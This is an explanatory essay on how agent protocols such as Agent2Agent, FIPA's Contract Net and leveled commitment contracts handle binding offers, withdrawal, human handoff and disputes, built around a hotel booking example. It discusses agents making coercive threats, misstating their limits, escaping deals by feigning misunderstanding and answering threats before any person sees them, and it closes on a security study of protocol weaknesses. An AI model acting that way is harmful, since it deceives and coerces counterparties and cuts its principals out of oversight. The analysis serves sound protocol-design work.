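# Bargaining safeguards in protocols for communication and commerce between AI agents

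## Offers, commitments and conflict when AI agents bargain

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents already search for products, fill in forms and make purchases. As sellers deploy their own agents, buying agents will more often deal with other agents. The two agents may come from different developers, and their principals have opposed interests over the price. To deal with each other, they need a protocol, which, like those used for email and the web, is a published set of rules that sets which messages the parties may send, what each message contains and what a party's software does on receiving one.

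Since 2024, companies have published open protocols for agents, which anyone may read and implement. They fall roughly into three layers. Messaging protocols, such as Google's Agent2Agent, let one agent find another, give it a task and receive the result. Checkout protocols, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) of OpenAI and Stripe, describe the items, the total and the point at which the buyer confirms the purchase. Payment protocols, such as the Agent Payments Protocol and x402, cover the authority to spend and the movement of money. The layers overlap, since checkout protocols also carry payment details, but the division matters for bargaining because a promise made at one layer may not appear at the next. For example, an agent can write in a chat message that the price will hold until six, but the checkout record has no field for such a promise.

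Suppose a company's agent is looking for 40 hotel rooms for one night and may spend up to $180 a room, or $7,200 in all. The hotel's agent offers the rooms at $150 each, or $6,000 in all, until 18:00. The deal suits both sides, because the company would pay less than its limit and the hotel would fill rooms that might have stood empty. Then one side wants to back out. Another group might offer the hotel $200 a room at 16:00, or the company might call off its event at 17:30, half an hour after its agent accepted. In either case, the hotel's agent threatens to cancel the company's other bookings unless the company gives in.

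### Three senses of "binding"

Whether the hotel's offer binds it until 18:00 depends on what one means by the word.

The hotel's agent can sign the offer with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the offer and that nobody has altered it since. Security engineers call this non-repudiation, because the hotel cannot plausibly deny having made the offer unless it claims that somebody stole its key. But the signature does not stop the hotel from withdrawing the offer at 16:00 in another validly signed message.

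Software can bind a party more tightly by making an act impossible to undo. Suppose the buyer's agent puts $6,000 into escrow with a blockchain program that can only pay the hotel on a stated condition or return the money after a deadline. Neither side can then take the money early. But the program controls only what it holds, which doesn't include the 40 rooms, so the hotel can still break its promise by letting them to someone else, whatever happens to the money. Such programs are called "smart contracts", but the name overstates what they do. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) points out that in many cases the code merely carries out a contract whose terms are set out elsewhere. Automated deals can also be reversible. UNCITRAL mentions algorithmic trading platforms whose rules reverse erroneous transactions.

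The law also binds parties, because a court can order them to perform or to pay damages. For deals that machines make, the natural reference is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has ten articles. UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to member states that December. It has force only where a legislature enacts it. Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract, or to give effect to a single act such as an offer or an acceptance, solely because no human reviewed the steps involved. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose act it was. Otherwise, the act belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Under article 10, a party that breaks a rule of law cannot use its software as an excuse, and UNCITRAL reads this as covering failure to perform a contract.

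If a fault made the hotel's agent offer the rooms at $15 instead of $150, article 8 would stop the buyer from relying on the offer, provided that the hotel could not reasonably have expected its system to produce that price and the buyer knew, or should have known, this. Both conditions look easy to meet at $15, but a buyer offered $135 would probably keep the deal. States may leave article 8 out when they enact the rest, and the parties may agree not to apply it.

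The Model Law contains no rule on whether the hotel may withdraw before 18:00. UNCITRAL assumed that existing contract law could answer such questions, but contract law differs between countries. In *Dickinson v Dodds* (1876), the English Court of Appeal held that a seller who had promised to keep an offer open until Friday was free to sell to someone else on Thursday, because the buyer had given nothing in return for the promise. Under section 145 of the German Civil Code, by contrast, whoever makes an offer is bound by it unless they have excluded this. The same signed message can therefore bind a hotel in Munich but not one in London.

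### Why bargaining fails when a deal exists

Suppose the company has accepted and then backed out, and the dispute over the $6,000 is heading for court. A lawsuit costs both sides money, so both should prefer some settlement that avoids it. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why that reasoning so often fails between states. He imagined two parties dividing $100. Either can choose to fight, at a cost of $20 to each side, for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if the stake is worth 1, party A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, then both sides prefer any settlement that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of that range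 is the sum of the two costs, so as long as fighting costs anything, some settlement is better for both. This result assumes that the parties can divide the stake and do not enjoy gambling.

Fearon noted that economists had analysed pretrial bargaining in the same terms, so his account fits the hotel dispute fairly well. If the hotel has an even chance of winning its $6,000 and each side would pay $1,000 in legal costs, the claim is worth $2,000 to the hotel and the company expects to lose $4,000. Any payment in between leaves both better off than a trial. But if the hotel believes its chance is 90%, it will refuse anything under $4,400. The company will still pay no more than $4,000, so no payment is acceptable to both.

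Two sensible parties can hold such different beliefs because each knows things the other does not, such as what its own records contain or how badly it needs the money. They could tell each other, but each gains by shading the truth. In Fearon's model, letting one side announce its position without penalty changes nothing, because it would always pick the announcement that drew the mildest demand, so the other side has no reason to listen. The company's agent could claim a ceiling of $155 a room, but it would have the same motive to claim this whether the real ceiling was $155 or $180. A party that cannot learn the other's limit has to guess, and demanding more gets it a better deal if it guesses right but raises the risk of no deal. Its best demand often carries some risk of a breakdown, so bargaining can fail even when neither side has made a mistake.

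Costly signals can convince the other side when words cannot, because a party that was bluffing might not be willing to send them. States can send such a signal by mobilising troops, but doing so can itself start a war. Repeated dealings also help, because they make a reputation for honesty worth keeping. Reputation may be the more useful remedy for agents that trade often, if they can recognise each other from one deal to the next.

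The other obstacle that Fearon identified survives even when nobody has any secrets. A deal can be good for both sides and still fail because one of them will have reason to break it later. His main example is a state that is growing stronger. Each period, state A makes a demand, and state B accepts it or fights. A's chance of winning a war is *p*<sub>1</sub> now and will be *p*<sub>2</sub> from the next period on. Both sides discount each later period by a factor *δ* between 0 and 1. A would gladly promise to stay modest in future in return for peace today, but once it is strong nothing holds it to the promise. B attacks now, even if A hands over the entire stake in the first period, whenever

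*δp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *δ*)².

If *δ* is 0.9, A's chance of victory rises from 30% to 70%, and war reduces B's payoff by one period's worth of the stake, then fighting before the shift is worth 6 to B and peace is worth at most 2.8.

A similar problem arises in the hotel case. At 15:00 the company can still book elsewhere, but by evening the other hotels are full. If the hotel isn't bound to $150, it can then ask for $180. A buyer's agent that anticipates this may book a worse hotel at 15:00, and both sides lose a deal they wanted. A binding offer removes this problem but does little about the secrecy of the buyer's ceiling.

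Fearon considered a third explanation, that some stakes cannot be divided, but thought it weaker than the other two. Powell (2006) went further and argued that such cases are really commitment problems. This explanation matters little here because hotel bills can be divided to the cent. A more serious objection to applying the theory to a hotel and its customers is that they can go to court, while states have no court above them. A court may well be enough for a $6,000 claim between two firms in one city. But few people would sue over a $40 purchase across a border, so the parties have almost as little recourse to a court as Fearon's states.

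### Commitments and threats between AI systems

Jesse Clifton applied this theory to AI systems in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on how powerful AI systems, or people who rely on them, might end up in destructive conflict, coercion or other failures to cooperate. Clifton considers private information and the difficulty of credible commitment the most plausible rational explanations for war, and asks what changes when the parties are programs. Programs might be able to inspect one another's code, or to alter themselves or build successors so that a promise can't be broken. Either ability could lend credibility to peaceful deals that people could never have trusted.

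The ability to make binding commitments could also make threats credible. Clifton's research agenda uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. Systems that can commit quickly therefore have a reason to commit first, and two that commit at the same time may end up in conflict. It is unclear whether more openness would help. It lets each side see a dangerous commitment coming, but it also gives each side more reason to make one, because a commitment only influences an opponent who can see it. Clifton also notes that the law enforces sales contracts but does not typically let people make their threats credible by arranging to be locked up if they fail to carry them out. The agenda asks how different things would be if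 human institutions did not limit which commitments they support.

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies AI bargaining because it aims to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Its researchers believe that strategic threats by powerful AI agents, or by people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of such suffering. Readers can accept its narrower point about commitment without accepting that estimate. In a separate agenda, the center studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. One concern is that AI systems, or the humans involved, will lock in commitments that rule out such improvements. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, covers a wider range of problems. It sorts failures between AI systems into miscoordination,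 conflict and collusion, and lists information asymmetries and commitment problems among seven factors that contribute to them. Clifton co-wrote the report, so its agreement with the earlier agenda is not independent support.

The hotel's threat in the dispute over 40 rooms has the same structure, though the setting is very different. If the hotel only makes the threat in a chat message, the company may reasonably doubt it, because cancelling the other bookings would cost the hotel revenue. But the tools that make promises credible can do the same for threats. If the hotel set its reservation system to cancel the bookings automatically at 20:00 unless money arrived, the company would no longer doubt the threat.

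### Four tests for a protocol

For a protocol to support the hotel deal, and not just transmit text about it, its specification has to define four things.

| Test | What the specification has to define | In the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Binding offer | An offer that its maker cannot freely withdraw or change before it expires, and whether signature, software or law holds the maker to it | Must the hotel keep the price at $150 until 18:00? |
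| Revocation | Who may withdraw an offer, an acceptance or an agent's authority, until when, and with what penalty if any | Can the hotel pull out at 16:00, or the company at 17:30? |
| Handoff to a person | When an agent must pass a decision to a human, and whether deadlines keep running meanwhile | Does anyone at the company see the threat before its agent answers? |
| Dispute handling | What counts as evidence, who decides, and what remedy follows | Who rules on the $6,000, and from what record? |

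Here, "define" means that the specification gives an agreement a set form. Two agents can agree on almost anything in free text, but without such a form, a third party's software will not recognise the agreement and neither agent can count on the other to treat it the same way. For example, a penalty for withdrawal, which received serious attention in some earlier work on agents, means little until both sides calculate it the same way.

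Countries that enact the Model Law will not get the missing definitions from it. It leaves revocation to existing contract law and imposes no duty of human oversight, though the parties may write one into their contract and other laws may require it. The Model Law covers an agent that starts a dispute procedure named in the contract, but not the procedure as a whole. UNCITRAL repeatedly encourages parties to settle such matters in framework agreements or platform rules, and they could also do so in a protocol.

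The four tests do not cover threats, so a protocol could pass all of them and still deliver the hotel's threat to cancel the other bookings just as it delivered the offer.

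## How earlier agent standards defined offers and withdrawals

Researchers were writing rules for offers between programs decades before language-model agents existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes simulated networks of sensors and computers that tracked vehicle traffic over a wide area. No computer could do the whole job or was in charge of the others, so each invited bids from others to take on parts of the work.

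### The Contract Net protocol

A computer that has a task to hand out, called the manager in Smith's terms, announces the task to the others. The announcement describes the task, specifies who may bid and what a bid should contain, and sets a deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements they have received and bid on one that suits them. The manager awards the task to the bidder it prefers, without waiting for the deadline if a bid is already good enough. The winner, now called the contractor, does the work and reports the result. If the manager sends a termination message, the contractor stops work on the task and on anything it has subcontracted.

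Bids are binding in Smith's protocol. A computer can have several bids open and win several tasks at once, but it cannot refuse an award, so it must queue the tasks. Smith made bids binding to limit network traffic, since a right to refuse would add at least one message per award. The manager also saves messages by not telling losing bidders that they have lost. A computer may refuse only when the manager assigns it a task directly, without a bid.

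The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities based in Geneva, later turned this design into a standard for agents from different organisations. FIPA (2002) kept Smith's outline and added explicit messages for acceptance and rejection. Applied to the hotel case, its version runs as follows:

1. The company's agent sends several hotels a call for proposals for 40 rooms, with a deadline for replies.
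2. Each hotel's agent either proposes, stating its price and other conditions, or refuses. A proposal that arrives late is automatically rejected.
3. After the deadline, the company's agent accepts one proposal, several or none, and rejects the rest.
4. The chosen hotel's agent reserves the rooms and reports that it has done so, or reports a failure.

The commitment arises at the third step. Under FIPA, a proposal binds the agent that makes it, and once the other side accepts, the proposer "acquires a commitment to perform the task". FIPA does not mention a matching commitment by the company to pay.

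The protocol also leaves unclear how long a proposal binds the hotel while it waits for an answer. The deadline in the call only limits when proposals may arrive. The hotel's agent can attach a reply time of 18:00 to its own message, but FIPA defines this as the latest time at which the sender would like a reply, not as a promise to hold the price until then. Yet the protocol has no message for withdrawing a proposal, so if another group offers $200 a room at 16:00, the hotel's agent has no proper way to withdraw. It could sell the rooms anyway, wait for the company to accept, and then report a failure. But FIPA (2002), in its separate library of message types, defines a failure as an attempt that did not succeed, which poorly describes selling the rooms to someone else.

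The company's agent started the interaction, so it may cancel at any point. The hotel's agent then replies that the interaction is over or that the cancellation failed. FIPA says the interaction should end in a way acceptable to both sides, but explicitly leaves the effects of cancelling for others to work out. If the company calls off its event at 17:30, the protocol specifies which message its agent should send but not what the company owes. FIPA (2000) had already removed a cancellable version of a simpler protocol for making proposals and added a description of the issues with cancellable protocols.

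Either side might also escape a commitment by claiming not to understand a message. An agent that cannot interpret a message may reply that it did not understand, and FIPA notes that this reply may end the whole interaction, which may in turn void any commitments. For example, a hotel's agent could claim not to have understood an acceptance the hotel regretted.

### Messages defined by beliefs and intentions

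A proposal is only useful if both agents take the word to mean the same thing. To ensure this, FIPA defined each type of message by what the sender believes and intends. The basic type is *inform*. Agent *i* may inform agent *j* of a statement *φ* if

*B*<sub>i</sub>*φ* ∧ ¬*B*<sub>i</sub>(*Bif*<sub>j</sub>*φ* ∨ *Uif*<sub>j</sub>*φ*).

Here, *B*<sub>i</sub>*φ* means that *i* believes *φ*. The part in brackets means that *j* already has a view on *φ*, either a firm belief (*Bif*) or a leaning one way or the other (*Uif*). So *i* must believe *φ* and must not believe that *j* already has a view on it. The intended effect is that *j* comes to believe *φ* too (*B*<sub>j</sub>*φ*).

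FIPA built its bargaining messages from the inform message. When the hotel's agent proposes, it informs the company's agent that it will intend to reserve the rooms once the company's agent wants this on the stated terms. When the company's agent accepts, it informs the hotel's agent that it does want this. By these definitions, a deal consists of two reports about intentions, although FIPA's Contract Net describes the result as a commitment. Agents can drop intentions, and the cancel message only reports that the sender has dropped one. FIPA adds that the other agent is free to ignore even an explicit request to stop.

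The definitions also assume that agents are sincere. FIPA conceded in a footnote that an agent might have reasons not to be, such as protecting confidential information, and put these cases outside the specification. Such cases are common in bargaining. If the company's agent understates the most it will pay, it violates the definition of *inform*, but the hotel has no way of knowing.

Michael Wooldridge made this into a general objection in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998). Testing whether a program complies with such a standard requires establishing what the program believes, and there was no general method for determining that from someone else's code. If two hotels sent identical proposals, one honest and one not, an outsider with a complete record of the messages could not tell which one complied. Language models have hardly made this easier, since the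 other party's model usually runs on servers an outsider cannot inspect.

### Commitments that outsiders can check

In *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998), Munindar Singh argued that the meaning of a message should be public. On his view, a message changes the agents' commitments to each other, and anyone who has seen the messages can work out what those commitments are. In *Commitment Machines* (2002), Pınar Yolum and Singh turned this idea into a way of writing protocols.

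They write C(*x*, *y*, *p*) when agent *x* owes it to agent *y* to bring about *p*. A conditional commitment, CC(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*), means that *x* will owe *y* the result *q* if *p* comes about. The hotel's offer could be

CC(hotel, company, company promises $6,000, hotel reserves 40 rooms).

When the company's agent accepts, the company commits to paying $6,000 and the hotel commits to providing 40 rooms, whereas FIPA mentions only the bidder's commitment. Each party can end its commitment by fulfilling or canceling it, or the other party can release it from the commitment.

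A protocol in this style lists the commitments that each message creates or ends, and the agents may send messages in any order that leaves no commitment outstanding at the end. Yolum and Singh used NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods, as an example. The original NetBill required messages to follow a fixed sequence, but in their version a merchant could send the goods before the customer had agreed to a price, much as software companies give out trial copies.

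This largely answers Wooldridge's objection. If the hotel lets the rooms to another group after the company has accepted, the messages show that the hotel made a commitment it has not met, whatever its agent believed. But somebody still has to check whether the hotel kept 40 rooms free, because the messages alone do not show this. Identifying a breach also does not compensate the company. Yolum and Singh noted that an agent that cancels a commitment would usually take on another to make up for it, but they did not say how large the new commitment should be.

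### Paying to leave

In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser (2001) developed a proposal to let agents leave a contract by paying a penalty. They had first made the proposal five years earlier in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*. They pointed out that Smith's manager could terminate contracts without penalty only because its contractors were not self-interested. Designs for self-interested agents had usually made contracts impossible to leave.

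A leveled commitment contract consists of what each side must do, the price, and separate penalties for the buyer and the seller. Either side may leave at any time, for any reason, by paying its penalty to the other, and then neither side owes the price or the work.

Suppose the company has accepted the hotel's offer of 40 rooms for $6,000 and another group then offers the hotel $8,000. The company can still book elsewhere for $7,000. What happens next depends on the hotel's penalty:

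| Hotel's penalty | Does the hotel leave? | Hotel receives, net | Company pays, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Yes | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| $1,500 | Yes | $6,500 | $5,500 |
| $2,500 | No, because leaving would bring it only $5,500 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

If the hotel leaves, it earns $2,000 more for its rooms and the company spends $1,000 more on others, so together they are $1,000 better off. The penalty determines whether the hotel leaves and how the two share this gain. Any penalty between $1,000 and $2,000 leaves both better off, and at $1,500 each gains $500. With no penalty, the hotel gets the whole gain and the company is worse off than if the hotel had kept its word, so the acceptance gave the company no protection. A penalty of $2,500 keeps the hotel in a contract that both would be better off ending.

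The parties could instead list the events that release them, such as the hotel receiving an offer of more than $7,500. Sandholm and Lesser give several reasons why this works badly between automated agents. The list can become very long, and the principal may not think of every relevant event. Some events are also visible to only one side, which then has a reason to lie about them. For example, the hotel could invent an offer of $8,000 to get out of the deal. With a penalty, nobody has to verify the offer, because the hotel will pay $1,500 to leave only if leaving is worth that much to it.

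But each side may prefer to wait for the other to leave first. Suppose both penalties are $1,500 and the company has found rooms for $4,000. If the company leaves, it pays $5,500 in total and saves $500. If the hotel leaves first, the company collects the penalty and pays only $2,500. Similarly, the hotel nets $6,500 by leaving but $9,500 if the company leaves. Neither knows what the other has been offered. If the hotel has to decide first and thinks the company will leave with probability *q*, staying is worth $6,000 + $3,500*q* to the hotel, which is more than $6,500 when *q* is above one in seven. So both may stay in the contract even though each would gain by paying the penalty and leaving.

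Sandholm and Lesser's main result is that leveled commitment is worth having despite this. In one of their examples, the buyer's best alternative is equally likely to cost anything from 0 to 100, and the seller's is equally likely to bring in anything from 0 to 110. The buyer expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the seller expects to earn 55, so no fixed price suits both. With a price of 52.5 and penalties for withdrawing of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller, the buyer's expected cost falls to about 46 and the seller's expected income rises to about 62. The seller, which decides first, still holds out in case the buyer withdraws. An outside offer above 72.5 would cover the seller's lost price and penalty, but it withdraws only for more than 87.

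If the possible outside offers have known limits, the parties can also set the penalties so high that nobody leaves. A leveled contract can therefore do anything a fully binding one can, if the parties choose the penalties well. Sandholm and Lesser assume for most of their analysis that both sides know the odds of each other's outside offers. Two agents that have never dealt with each other would have to guess these odds, and the private information that made bargaining fail in Fearon's model would also make the penalties hard to set.

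A fixed penalty may also be too low by the evening. If the company had to pay $8,500 for other rooms at 20:00, the hotel would gain $500 by withdrawing and the company would lose $1,000, even after the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser mention penalties that rise over time, which would suit a hotel booking better, but they keep penalties constant in their analysis.

Payment could be secured through escrow, with a blockchain program holding $1,500 from the hotel and releasing it to the company if the hotel's agent declares that it is leaving the deal. If the hotel lets the rooms to others without saying so, someone still has to establish that it did. Similar penalties on the company's other bookings would also weaken the hotel's threat to cancel them, since each cancellation would cost the hotel money and compensate the company.

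### IBM's Agent Communication Protocol

FIPA's standards did not spread far beyond research. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, found that publications on FIPA's language and other agent communication languages peaked in 2003, at about 44 per 100,000 works in computer science. They mainly blame the agents, which could not reason well enough to be worth connecting. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, stress the effort developers had to put into writing shared vocabularies by hand. Language models ease both problems because they can understand an offer in ordinary English, but agents still need a fixed form that shows when an offer binds and how it ends.

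IBM released its Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025 to connect agents built with different tools. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) trace the protocol to FIPA's language and say the protocol has typed messages for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering. If that were right, a recent protocol from a large company would already have had the basic message types for bargaining.

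The interface that IBM published in 2025 does not appear to contain these types. It is organised around "runs", in which a client sends input to an agent and the agent works on it. Each message has a role, which identifies the sender as a user or an agent, and one or more parts containing text, files or other data. A run can be in progress, completed, failed or cancelled, among other states, and an agent can pause it to wait for further input, possibly from a person. An agent could write "I propose $150 a room" in a message, but the protocol would treat this like any other text. Cancelling stops the run and carries no penalty. The name may have caused some of the confusion, since Yuan and colleagues attribute an Agent Communication Protocol to a different developer, AgentUnion.

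In August 2025 the team behind IBM's protocol announced that it would merge its work into Agent2Agent under the Linux Foundation and wind down its own protocol. Agent2Agent likewise tracks a job through task states, such as "working" and "completed".

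## Agent2Agent and its task messages

Google introduced Agent2Agent in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0, the first stable version, followed in March 2026, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The protocol lets agents from different companies work together without access to each other's models, memory or tools. The client is the agent that makes a request (the company's agent in the hotel case), and the server is the agent that handles it (the hotel's agent). One stated goal of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is to let agents negotiate the format of their exchange, such as text, files or structured data, but this goal does not cover negotiating price.

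### Cards, messages, tasks and artifacts

A client usually starts by reading the server's agent card, a file that the server publishes at a standard address on its website. The card lists the agent's name, contact addresses, login methods and skills. Each skill has a plain-language description, tags and sometimes example requests. The hotel's card could advertise group bookings, but a card has no standard field for prices or the terms of withdrawal.

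The client then sends a message with one or more parts, which can hold text, a file, a link to a file or structured data of any kind. Each message also has a role, which is "user" if the client sent it and "agent" if the server did. The server can answer with a single message or open a task, which is a record of the job with its own identifier, a current state and any results. A result, such as a booking confirmation, is called an artifact.

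Apart from a value for "unknown", a task can be in eight states:

| State | Meaning | Can the task go on? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The server has acknowledged the task | Yes |
| Working | The server is processing it | Yes |
| Input-required | The server needs more input | Yes, after a pause |
| Authorisation-required | The server needs a login or an approval | Yes, after a pause |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | No |
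| Failed | The task ended with an error | No |
| Canceled | The task ended early at someone's request | No |
| Rejected | The server decided not to do the task | No |

The server sets a task's state, and the client can only send another message or ask the server to cancel. Agent2Agent has no state for an open or accepted offer. It also uses the same kind of message for everything, whereas FIPA had separate messages for proposing and accepting.

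### The hotel booking as a message trace

If the deal for 40 rooms goes smoothly, it might pass through the protocol like this:

| Time | What happens | What the protocol registers | Where the terms are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | The company's agent asks for 40 rooms for one night | A message from the client; a new task, first submitted and then working | Number of rooms and date in free text |
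| 15:05 | The hotel's agent offers them at $150 each until 18:00 | The task becomes input-required, with a message attached | **Price and deadline** in free text or application data |
| 17:00 | The company's agent accepts | A message from the client on the same task, which returns to working | Acceptance in free text or application data |
| 17:01 | The hotel's agent reserves the rooms and confirms | The task becomes completed and has an artifact | **Price** inside the artifact, again as text or application data |

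Application data here means structured data whose fields the agents' developers choose. For example, the hotel's agent could send a field called "valid until" with the value 18:00. The protocol would deliver the field without interpreting it. A language model could probably interpret the words, but it could not determine whether the hotel was promising to hold the price or only estimating how long the rooms would last.

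Another hotel's developer might regard the quote as a result. The specification advises servers to return results as artifacts, not in messages, so this developer would send the quote as an artifact and mark the task completed. The company's agent would then have to open a second task to accept the quote. Both designs comply with the specification, so a program that checks only task states cannot distinguish an unanswered quote from a finished booking.

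At 16:00 the other group offers the hotel $200 a room. The hotel's agent can now move the task to rejected, because a server may do this at the start or later, once it has determined that it "can't or won't proceed". If the company's agent then tries to accept at 17:00, it receives an error, since a task that has ended takes no more messages. The hotel's agent could even reject the task after the acceptance, as long as it had not yet marked the task completed. Agent2Agent does not make the hotel's offer binding and gives the hotel a way to withdraw it, unlike FIPA's Contract Net, which made a proposal binding and gave the bidder no proper way to withdraw.

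### What CancelTask promises

Suppose instead that the deal goes through and the company calls off its event at 17:30. Its agent can use CancelTask, which asks the server to stop the task. The server has to try, but the specification does not guarantee success, because the task may already have ended or the server may not support cancelling at that stage. In the trace above, the hotel's agent marked the task completed at 17:01, so it would return a TaskNotCancelableError.

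Whether the company is too late depends on how the hotel's developers defined the task. If they had kept the task open until the guests checked out, the same request at 17:30 might have succeeded. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists more precise rules on cancelling, but the error's definition gives tasks that have ended only as an example, so servers may refuse in other cases too. A server may even refuse every request. The sample agent in *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, answers any attempt to cancel with the error "cancel not supported". That agent only returns a greeting, so refusing has little effect, but a booking agent could do the same.

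If the server does cancel, the task becomes canceled. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, adds that the client should then expect no more updates on the task. Neither document requires the server to undo what it has already done. If the hotel's agent has reserved the rooms and charged a deposit, canceling the task does not release the rooms or return the money. The company's agent could ask for a refund in the request's optional field for extra information, but the server does not have to act on it. There is also no field for a penalty of the kind Sandholm and Lesser proposed, and the task's state is the same whether the company owes the hotel nothing or the full $6,000.

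### Requests for input and approval

The specification defines input-required as a need for additional "user input", but the "user" in this protocol is the client, which here is another program. In one of the specification's examples, an agent asked to book a flight requests the departure city and destination. The client could ask its principal or answer from information it already has, and the server would not see which it did. The hotel's agent could therefore include its threat to cancel the company's other bookings in a request for input, and the company's agent could give in before anyone at the company had read the threat.

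The authorisation-required state comes closer to a handoff to a person. The specification mentions human approval before a destructive action as one reason for a server to use it. The server may ask a person directly, or put the task into this state and leave the client to obtain the approval. The client can then contact a person, contact another agent, or provide the authorisation itself. If the client is working on a task for a third agent, it can pass the request on to that agent, which has the same choices. A developer can implement human approval with these features, but a server that receives an authorisation has no standard way to check that a person gave it.

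The client also has no equivalent state. If the company wants a manager to approve anything above $5,000, its agent cannot put the hotel's task on hold while it asks her. It can send a message asking for more time or leave the offer unanswered as the deadline approaches. The protocol cannot extend the deadline, because 18:00 is only text in a message or a value in the hotel's data.

A manager could follow the deal as it happens, because a server may send the same updates to several recipients. The specification gives the example of team members monitoring a long task. But receiving updates does not let her stop her agent from replying.

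### Evidence in a dispute

The protocol's standard errors cover problems such as a missing task, an unsupported file type or the wrong version. It has no operation, state or error for claiming that the other party has broken a deal. If the hotel rents the rooms to the other group after confirming the company's booking, the company's agent cannot reopen the completed task. It can start a new task that refers to the old one and complain in free text, but the hotel's agent may reject the new task.

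The record may also be incomplete. The server decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and it need not keep those sent before the task existed. According to the specification, messages are not a reliable way to deliver critical information, and clients cannot count on finding them in the history unless the parties have arranged this separately. A hotel can therefore delete an offer it made in a message from the history and still comply. The company can keep its own copy, but the core protocol has no field for signing a message, so the hotel could deny having sent it.

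A message has no standard field for the time either. A task's status can include a timestamp, but the server records it. If the company claims it accepted at 17:59 and the hotel claims the acceptance arrived at 18:01, the task record contains only the hotel's time.

### How extensions work

Developers can add what is missing without changing the core protocol. According to *Extensions in A2A*, anyone may define an extension, and an extension may add data, requirements, operations and state machines. Suppose a group of hotels wants a standard form for binding offers. Their extension would work as follows:

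1. The group publishes a specification for the extension and gives it a unique identifier in the form of a web address, which should include a version number.
2. Each hotel that supports the extension lists the identifier on its agent card. It can add a description, settings such as the longest time for which it will hold a price, and a flag that makes the extension required.
3. The company's agent reads the card and activates the extension by naming its identifier in each request. Over the web, it does this in a header called A2A-Extensions.
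4. The agents put the identifier on the messages or artifacts concerned and store the extension's data in their metadata. The price of $150 and the deadline of 18:00 now have fixed places, and both agents' software can follow the published rules for reading them.

*A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the mechanism with a small extension that adds timestamps to messages and artifacts. This would give the company its own record of having accepted at 17:59, although the hotel might still dispute the accuracy of the company's clock. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) was published with its own A2A extension, and it requires each agent that supports the extension to declare on its card which role it plays in a payment.

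If the hotel marks an extension as required and the company's agent does not activate it, the hotel's agent must return an error. The A2A Project's guide to extensions gives the example of an agent that accepts only messages signed by their author. Signed messages would supply some of the evidence that the core protocol lacks, but the company could use the hotel's replies as evidence against the hotel only if the hotel signed them too. The guide advises against requiring extensions that only add data. An extension for binding offers could probably still be marked as required, because it would also change how a client has to phrase an acceptance.

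A client cannot mark an extension as required. Stephens and colleagues write that extensions let clients set additional requirements for remote agents. But under the specification, a server that does not support the requested version of an extension should ignore the request for it and carry on, unless the server's own card marks the extension as required. A buyer's agent that insists on binding offers therefore has to check the seller's card for the relevant extension in advance and go elsewhere if it is missing. Otherwise, it may mistake an ordinary offer for a binding one.

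An extension can represent an open offer in more than one way. Aion's *What are extensions*, a software vendor's summary of the mechanism, distinguishes extensions that add operations, those that add states or transitions, and those that give existing messages and tasks a more specific meaning. A hotel could use the last kind to leave the task in input-required and add a sub-state such as "offer open until 18:00" in the metadata. Older software would still understand that the hotel was waiting for a reply, but a new state outside the standard list might confuse it. To handle withdrawal, the extension could add an operation that states the penalty, which CancelTask does not do.

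Companies can also control extensions with software that sits between the agents. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* documents a gateway whose operator can allow, remove or reject particular extensions in either direction, and can refuse incoming requests that lack a given extension. A hotel chain could use this to require the binding-offer extension in requests to all its agents, but a badly configured gateway could remove the extension from a request without the agents intending it.

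Even when both agents have activated an extension, the core protocol only handles its identifier and carries its data. If the hotel's agent declares that it supports binding offers and then withdraws one, Agent2Agent provides no penalty. The extension would have to specify a penalty and a way to collect it.

### Trust in the other agent

The company's agent also needs evidence that it is dealing with the hotel. Normal web security lets it check which website it has reached. The hotel can also sign its agent card with its private key, just as it could sign an offer. Signing is optional, and the specification recommends but does not require that clients verify a signature before they trust a card.

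In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined what can go wrong even when every agent follows the rules and uses every optional protection, including signed cards. They used language models to turn the text of version 1.0 of the protocol into 929 statements, built a map of 37 states and 76 transitions from them, and searched the map for gaps. The search produced 17 candidate weaknesses. An automated check discarded one, and three authors reviewed the other 16 by hand. They removed one duplicate and four that existing rules prevent, which left 11.

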